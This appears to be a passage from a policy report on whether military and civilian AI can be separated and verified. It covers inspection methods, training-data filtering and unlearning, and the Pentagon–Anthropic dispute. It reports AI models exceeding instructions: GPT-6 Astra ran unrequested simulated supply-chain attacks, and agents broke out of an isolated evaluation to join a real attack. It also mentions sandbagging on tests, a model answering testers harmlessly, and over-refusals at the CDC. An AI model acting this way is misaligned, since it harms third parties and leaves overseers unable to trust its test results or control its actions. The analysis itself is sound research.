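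Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024, because models were too unreliable for most military work and armed forces would have to test them and retrain staff. He contrasted this with the early chip industry, in which Fairchild Semiconductor earned up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military and NASA and designed its products to suit them.

Several of his observations are now out of date. He described military use of general-purpose models as very limited, but armed forces have since become customers of the leading AI companies. He also thought that models could do very little harm, whereas developers now restrict the hacking abilities of their strongest ones. And he was somewhat reassured that every company making the most advanced models was American, which gave those companies some control over military use. Chinese developers now compete with them and publish the weights of many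 of their models. These changes make the spillover larger and weaken one of the barriers he relied on.

### A drone and a research model

A model that recognises targets for a drone works on images and would be useless for drafting a contract. An expert who had the model and its training data could probably work out its purpose easily. But an outsider sees only the drone, and Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone because many military ones look just like civilian ones. Hickey's high rating for hardware makes more sense for a missile battery, which has no civilian equivalent. A state can therefore keep its drone software completely separate from its civilian AI without outsiders being able to see the difference.

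A general research model is harder to classify, even with full access. For example, a government laboratory working on explosives and a company working on fertiliser could use the same model, in the same data centre, to read scientific papers, write code and propose experiments. Both uses would require the same chips and the same training, and switching from civilian to military work might take no longer than opening an account. Inspecting the model would not reveal military use, because there would be no separate military version. The evidence would be in the records of who had used the model and what they had asked, which the laboratory and the company would both want to keep secret.

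Better access would solve much of the detection problem for drones, but for research models that access would have to include the users' work, which makes the disclosure problem about as bad as it could be.

### What an inspector would have to establish

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that defines AI verification as the ability to confirm independently such things as how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. None of these settles whether a system is military, which Hickey thinks depends on who uses it. Negotiators would need to define the label by something inspectors can measure. For example, a model might count as "civilian" if its developers used no weapons data, or if it scores below a certain level on a test of hacking ability.

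*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out what checking such rules would involve. States would declare their large computing sites and what they did there, using methods that kept the details confidential. An inspector would then have to establish that the state had described this work accurately and had done no undeclared work.

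For declared work, the inspector must check that the state trained or ran the models it reported, and that those models follow the rules. For undeclared work, the inspector must check that known sites are not also doing unreported work, and that there are no hidden sites. Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) has since examined how each of the agency's methods could apply to AI.

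The whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false report, a forbidden model or extra work at a known site, but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. A state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, so the inspectors' chance of catching it would be about 30 per cent.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and perhaps on home computers. The limit suits rules about training the largest models, but it leaves a serious gap for military labels. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military uses, and that the largest models might be dangerous even without mass deployment. They also think inspectors might be able to confirm that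 90 per cent of a large model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily all of it. The rest could include the weapons data that the label was supposed to exclude.

### What each kind of check could show

Counting chips would show how much AI a country could train or run, but not what it was using the chips for. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Hickey thinks inspectors could track these machines and large quantities of chips. States could also keep a register of who owns the chips. It might help an enemy to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register would help to expose hidden sites if chips went missing from it. However, it might leave out gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised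 ones.

Heat and electricity supply can help outsiders detect a large data centre, but they do not reliably show whether it is training a model or answering customers, since both use a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Meters inside the building could be more useful, because inspectors could estimate how much computing had taken place and compare it with the amount declared.

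Inspectors' accounting of chip use would always have some margin of error. If 10,000 chips ran for 100 days and inspectors could account for all but 2 per cent of the computing time, the missing time would equal 200 chips running for the whole period. That might be enough to fine-tune a civilian model for military work.

Site visits would allow inspectors to count chips, look for tampering and install meters. They worked well for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because inspectors could read serial numbers and watch the missiles being destroyed. But Hickey warns that even if inspectors found a permitted AI model in a weapon, its owner could easily replace the software after they left. Visits were difficult even for the victorious Allies after the First World War, who had to pick out arms production among some 7,000 factories in Germany. Many machines could make either military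 or civilian goods, and the company Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits, which a great power that had not lost a war would be unlikely to accept.

Workload records, which show what work chips have done, come closer to what a rival wants to know. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check them without handing over the contents. The data centre produces a short code from each piece of data, program or model that it uses. The code reveals nothing about the original but would no longer match if someone changed the original. Later, the state being checked sends the original material to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes and run the agreed tests, and only the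 results come out.

The codes could come from security features in the chips or from devices attached to the network between them. Some leading chips already have such features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential testing with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. A suspicious government would also struggle to confirm that a rival's chips contained nothing hidden, because methods that might examine an advanced chip completely would destroy it. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce network devices in as little as several months, though the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are still unclear.

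Model tests measure destructive capability directly, but they are informative only if inspectors have the model that the state really uses. Testing a public chatbot would miss a private version used for cyberattacks, and a dishonest operator might recognise the testers and give them harmless answers. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open problems. A government might also not want tests of a military model to reveal, for instance, that it could find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers.

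Staff may be better evidence of a project's purpose than its machines, because an engineer usually knows whether the customer is a hospital or an air force. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, and consider these the easiest measures to introduce. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They may work worst for secret military projects, where they matter most, because those teams could be small and carefully chosen, while large commercial projects involve many people.

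Most of these proposals concern how developers build models and run them at scale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises the possibility that states could agree not to use advanced AI in nuclear systems or military research, but leaves methods for detecting such use to future work.

### Whether separation takes AI out of the dead zone

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify different agreements. They judged that rules on computing in data centres were not yet verifiable but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. These forecasts depend on governments paying for the work. Harack (2026) nevertheless argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies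 reveal their secrets.

Separating military and civilian computing sites would make inspection easier. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit without seeing secrets. This would reduce what Vaynman and Volpe call integration at each site, even if AI remained in use everywhere. Companies would still worry about trade secrets, but a data centre that did no military work could be about as open to inspection as a civilian nuclear plant.

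Inspectors would need less access to military sites than to civilian ones. A state has a reason to disguise a weapons project as a chatbot but hardly any reason to do the reverse, so inspectors need to check the civilian label. A rival could accept some closed military buildings if it was confident that everything outside them was civilian.

That confidence would be harder to reach if the closed buildings were large. Outsiders might estimate their computing power from the electricity supply, but they would not know whether it was used to plan logistics or design pathogens. A state could also move its most alarming work there from a civilian site and then pass every inspection of the civilian site. The country's civilian AI would have left the dead zone, but its military AI would be harder to inspect than before. Military secrecy could also keep inspectors from knowing where the sites are.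 Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to secret locations.

Confidential testing, if it worked, would reduce the need for separation, because inspectors could check a site that did both military and civilian work and learn only whether it had followed the rules. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals assuming that treaties might have to cover secret military uses of AI. Persuading an army to connect its most sensitive computers to a testing system would be as much a political problem as a technical one. Separation could be an easier way to begin, because states could open their civilian sites to inspectors before they trusted confidential testing enough to allow it at military ones.

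Neither approach deals fully with conversion. Turning a space launcher into a missile force would have required new silos and years of visible work, whereas a state can copy a civilian model to a military site as a file. An inspection certificate for the civilian site would still be accurate, but it would not cover the copy. Baker and colleagues mention one possible remedy, which is to encrypt a model so that it runs only on chips with approved security features. This could make a civilian model much harder to move, if those features withstood government tampering. The remedy would also require the government to keep its best civilian models away from its own armed forces.

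## Whether destructive capability can be kept out of general-purpose models

A civilian label on a general-purpose model is accurate only if the model lacks destructive capability. The training that makes a model useful to programmers and scientists can also make it useful to attackers. Researchers have tried to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing dangerous knowledge from finished models, and restricting what users may ask. Leaving material out has worked best so far, though only in fairly small models and for specialised subjects. The experiments give little reason to think it would work for hacking.

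### How destructive skill arises without being sought

During pre-training, a model learns whatever helps it predict text, and its developers do not choose its skills one by one. Hickey notes that GPT-4 could find its way around a map and produce a drawing in typesetting code, although OpenAI had not trained it for either task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 (2019) picked up some basic French from English documents that happened to contain a few French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue that models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated documents.

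In software, defence and attack begin with the same work. If a bank asks a model to check the program that handles customer log-ins, the model has to read the code, work out how the program would respond to unexpected input, and show that any suspected flaw is real. The bank will use the findings to repair the flaw, but a thief could use them to break in. A developer who trained the model to overlook such flaws would also make it worse at repairing software.

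Other sciences have a similar overlap. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacturing, which takes some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. In engineering, a model that can help design an airliner's controls could probably help design a missile's.

### The cyber results of 2026

General training has produced destructive capability most clearly in hacking. OpenAI rates its models for cyber danger. It first treated one as "High" in February 2026, as a precaution, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached. Astra is a general-purpose model. In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed leading results in several fields besides cybersecurity and said ChatGPT subscribers would also get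 the model.

The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software the victim relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the figures reflect a readiness to exceed instructions as well as skill. The attacks were simulated, and a well-defended network might be harder to break into.

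AI systems have broken into real networks too. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model cannot easily reproduce it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small by commercial standards. A program searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all documents with two or more such terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder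 version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need. A model can score 46 per cent on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below an unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated after training. The researchers saw no loss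 of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could resist.

Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter, which removes individual words and phrases, alongside one that removes whole documents. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to be good at anything dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. With word-level filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The word-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly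 worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

Filtering had more effect in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter missed, or from documents that a user supplied. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models already answered well when given the relevant passage. A filtered model with web search may therefore be more capable than its test scores suggest, though someone who can find the passage may not need the model.

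Slow retraining may also be weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models from O'Brien and colleagues' study and found that a mathematical rearrangement requiring little computation could erase or reverse the filtered models' advantage without changing the models' behaviour. An inspector therefore could not conclude from slow retraining that a model's developers had withheld anything.

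### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch. Removing knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, would be cheaper. A widely tested method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal activity shifts towards a random pattern when it processes dangerous text but stays mostly the same on other text. The model then performs very badly on the dangerous subject until someone retrains it.

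In Rathi and Radford's largest models, word-level filtering took 13 times as much retraining to undo as the unlearning method RMU, and document filtering took only about one and a half times as much as RMU. Roland and colleagues tried another unlearning method on an 800-million-parameter model, and retraining on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique, circuit breaking, and found that it wore off even when they retrained the model on harmless encyclopedia text, so an office that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

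Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it made models worse at using dangerous passages a user supplied. Combining the two gave the broadest protection, but no combination stopped every attack.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed knowledge while the model was still learning. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and began by filtering out the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they took some of the text they had removed and adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting it. They then counted how much medical text each model needed in retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters:

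| Method | Retraining needed to catch up (million tokens) | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 0.59 |

The last column compares each model with an unfiltered one, and lower figures are better. Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone did, with only slightly more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. But the protection is still weak. On this measure, an attacker could undo the suppression with about 2 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion used in the model's initial training.

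Document filtering looks far weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in O'Brien and colleagues', where it withstood 300 million tokens of retraining. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much retraining a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and much of that skill is probably vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialised questions. A government could not use either figure to predict how much retraining its own model would withstand.

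### Retraining by a government

These experiments are mainly about outsiders with limited means. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for them would be finding good material to retrain on, since the WMDP tests and accompanying text cost more than $200,000 to produce. That might stop a small terrorist group, but a rival state is worried about the government that controls the model. That government could easily afford the material, and the developer might still have the documents it filtered out.

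Rathi and Radford consider it an advantage that a developer could restore dual-use material to a filtered model fairly efficiently, because a company could then offer the filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. To a rival, this would mean that the armed forces could turn the filtered civilian model into a military one fairly easily. Filtering therefore protects better against misuse by the public than against a state that later decides to use the model for military purposes.

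### Restricting what users may ask

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and control who gets to use it. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, or reserve the full model for approved users. OpenAI combined these approaches for Astra. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Such restrictions preserve the model's abilities for approved users, though they may block legitimate requests from everyone else.

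Precise filtering of training data and refusal training can apparently reinforce each other, while cruder filtering may make refusals less accurate. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that has never read about a subject can still recognise it well enough to refuse to discuss it. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with word-level filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

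Restrictions do little to reassure a rival about the model's owner, who can retrain the model to stop refusing and switch off the screening programs. Patell and Guest point out that a government relying on refusals might have to show that nobody had altered the model since training.

Roland and colleagues built access control into the model itself. They gave it a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a programming language that stood in for specialised code). Training on text about a subject always adjusted that subject's module, but only sometimes adjusted the core. An operator could then remove any module, and with it much of what the model had learned about the subject. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering. One training run also produced versions that would have needed five runs with filtering.

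The modules did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject. With a module removed, the model could predict text on that subject about as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. The 60 per cent figure is high partly because a model can predict much of a scientific paper just from knowing English and how papers are written.

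A state could use such modules to release a reduced model for civilian use and keep the complete one for its armed forces. This would separate military from civilian AI by model, but both versions would come from the same training run. Even if a rival were sure that the civilian version was harmless, it might still not know who was using the complete one.

### Biological knowledge and hacking skill

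O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against dangers that depend on precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of the training documents, and a filter can remove most of those documents. Filtering has been much less reliable at preventing general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which do not depend on precise knowledge.

Much of the biology that worries governments consists of precise details. For example, one question in the WMDP-Bio benchmark asks which mutations appeared when a flu virus became able to spread through the air between mammals. A model is unlikely to work that out from novels and news reports, so it probably won't know the answer if its developers remove the research papers from its training data. However, WMDP-Bio also covers viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells and have uses in medicine.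 A filter strict enough to satisfy a frightened rival might make the model less helpful to doctors who work with these vectors.

Filtering has limits even in biology. The WMDP-Bio benchmark tests knowledge, so it cannot show whether a model could guide someone through a real project. Some biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of one, Evo 2, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by retraining it on those genomes. It adds that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

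Hacking skill is harder to isolate because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the shared core learned from a large collection of general code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers but left its programming knowledge largely intact. The researchers did not test whether the model also got worse at finding flaws in a program. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

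To stop a model from finding flaws in software, a developer would probably have to make it much worse at understanding code, which is one of the main things customers want from it. Filtering might still remove narrower knowledge, such as how a particular kind of power station's control systems work. That could slow an attacker down, but a capable model might be able to learn what it was missing if someone gave it the manual.

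### Research that leads to weapons

A model with no knowledge of weapons could still speed up research that leads to them, and Patell and Guest point out that a state could use the results without using the AI again. For example, a model might help engineers find a lighter, stronger material for aircraft that weapons designers could then use in missiles. To prevent this, a developer would have to stop the model from helping with a wide range of useful research, which Patell and Guest think might be prohibitively costly.

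The same difficulty applies to research on AI. A harmless model could help build a more capable successor that was not harmless. To rule this out, each model would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same restrictions. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard, and also dangerous, because developers might lose the ability to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong.

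### What separation could cover

Keeping destructive capabilities in separate models is most feasible for systems that do a single job, such as recognising targets for a drone, because a civilian model does not need that skill. The same approach could plausibly extend to specialised knowledge that comes from a limited literature, including parts of virology and perhaps of nuclear physics. A civilian model without that knowledge would be less useful for advice on weapons, at least until its owner retrained it or supplied the missing documents.

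On present evidence, hacking and general research ability could not be confined to separate military models without making civilian models much less useful. A state could still keep separate staff, budgets and computing sites for military use of these capabilities. It could also restrict how civilians use them, but the civilian models would still have them. An honest label on a model like Astra could state that its developer restricts its hacking ability, but not that the model has none.

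## How governments and companies divide military from civilian AI now

Governments and companies already separate military from civilian AI in several ways. The United States mostly does so through different versions of the same commercial product. The European Union relies more on law and research funding, while China has spent a decade trying to bring its military and civilian sectors closer together. Hardly any of these divisions are meant to reassure a rival, which affects what they separate.

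### Who gets the full model

Some AI companies sell one model with different restrictions for different customers. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI does it with the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The companies base the restrictions on how much they trust each customer, and trusted customers could include both banks and spy agencies.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer an earlier Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. NASA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, were among the agencies that soon began deploying it, according to news reports cited in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A rival therefore could not tell whether an organisation's work was military just from learning that it had Mythos.

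Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used it since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has a system that monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The terms of use are also looser. By January 2026 they allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the department used the model.

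Loose restrictions are a poor sign that a model is meant for military use, because civilian customers may need them too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable there.

### Military versions of commercial models

The AI products most plainly labelled as military do fairly ordinary work. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that staff can use ChatGPT Mil for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms. Some uses of the platform are closer to soldiering; the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used it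 to produce a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

AI for combat runs on classified networks. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the department is developing it separately, but the networks and security rules are more separate than the models. The Pentagon uses commercial models on both classified and unclassified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A foreign analyst who looked for products with "Mil" in the name would find the office software and miss the models that help to analyse targets.

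The Pentagon has also planned to train its own military versions of companies' language models. Until 2026, these models could read classified documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train a copy of a company's model, inside an approved data centre, on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

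The military would then have a separate model as well as a separate site, because its version would have different weights and contain information that the civilian one lacked. But that version would start as a copy of the civilian model, with whatever destructive capability that model already had. The Pentagon could repeat the process whenever the company released a better model.

It is unclear how far this plan has gone. Vincent's September 2026 article refers to "military-tuned" models without explaining how they were tuned. The phrase could mean that the models were retrained on secret data, or only that they were given new instructions and refuse fewer requests, and a rival would want to know which.

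The barriers around these systems are mainly meant to keep military information in. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's systems and is not used to train its public models. No similar barrier stops a new civilian model from moving into military use, which is what a nervous rival would worry about.

Armed forces also have a practical reason to avoid stricter separation, because they might fall behind if they cut themselves off from commercial models. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems, though this is only one person's experience of an unclassified platform.

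### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon treats general-purpose AI as a commercial product that can serve almost any part of the department. In July 2025 it chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work, under contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Doug Matty, the official in charge, said that using commercially available products would speed up the adoption of AI in warfighting, intelligence, business and office systems.

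In 2026 the department reached agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. TechSpot lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply cloud computing, so the department could run models on existing secure commercial systems. Nvidia offers open models, which the armed forces can inspect and modify themselves.

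The Pentagon wanted more suppliers partly because it had come to depend on one. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that relying on any single company was a mistake because the leading model changes so often. His reasoning makes sense for a buyer. Having more suppliers also means that a rival trying to identify American companies that do military AI work would now have to include most of the industry's leaders.

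### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the supplier the Pentagon had depended on. In autumn 2025 the two began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

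The Pentagon argued that the government and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

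Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

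| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk covered** | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product or its data |
| **Court** | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| **Ruling** | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
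| **Present effect** | Injunction against the government | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had based its entire rationale on a four-page memorandum. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems, and Lin concluded that it was punishing the company for criticising its views on AI. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say "we are very close here". Her ruling also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors.

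The appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority did not think the law required malicious intent, while the dissenting judge did. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was apparently the CDC episode, which involved the commercial version of Claude. If so, restrictions on a civilian product counted against Anthropic as a military supplier.

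In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

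Under the ruling, ordinary training and safety restrictions can now count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt what the government wants to do, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A company might respond by making a separate military model without the restrictions, which would at least sharpen the line between military and civilian AI. Or it might decide that restrictions are a commercial risk and weaken them in all its models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court of a similar outcome, in which developers would become reluctant to set safeguards at all.

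The ban on Claude has also produced an unusual record, because where it applies, a contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether anyone, including a subcontractor, is using Claude to perform the military contract. The contractor may still use Claude for unrelated office work. A government that wanted to label military AI could ask contractors the same question about every model. It would have to rely largely on what they reported, and a rival would benefit only if the government shared some of the answers.

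### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which deliberately combines civilian science with national security. The Department of Energy runs it through the national laboratories, three of which design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The laboratories are to link their supercomputers and scientific data in an "American Science and Security Platform", train models for research on it, and build AI agents that can plan and run experiments. Research subjects include biotechnology, new materials, semiconductors and nuclear energy. The department also expects the work to help maintain the nuclear stockpile and speed up the development of defence materials.

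There are good scientific reasons to combine this work. A model that predicts how a metal behaves under extreme heat and pressure could help design both fusion reactors and warheads, and separate programmes would pay twice for the same computers and experiments. The laboratories also have decades of practice at keeping classified and open research on separate networks.

A rival, however, could read the published papers on fusion or batteries without knowing what the same models were doing on the classified side, and would expect both civilian and classified work from the platform's name. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell to the public, were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part in December 2025. A few months later, when Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that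 used the company's AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites the instruction but does not describe the work, which may have been routine.

### China's military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to let the armed forces draw on private companies and universities, and to put defence technology to civilian use. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and since 2017 he has chaired the commission that oversees it.

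American officials have often treated China's policy of military-civil fusion as if it had already succeeded. In 2020 Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States because they had ties to institutions that supported the policy. Officials also cited it when they restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. They reasoned that any Chinese company might pass its technology to the army, so chips sold to a civilian customer could reach the military.

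In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials were treating fusion as something China had already achieved, when it was still largely a goal. China had adopted the policy partly because its defence industry was so closed, and state-owned arms makers had little reason to welcome private competitors. Kania and Laskai also thought Chinese planners were trying to imitate the American system, in which the armed forces had long bought technology from private companies and universities.

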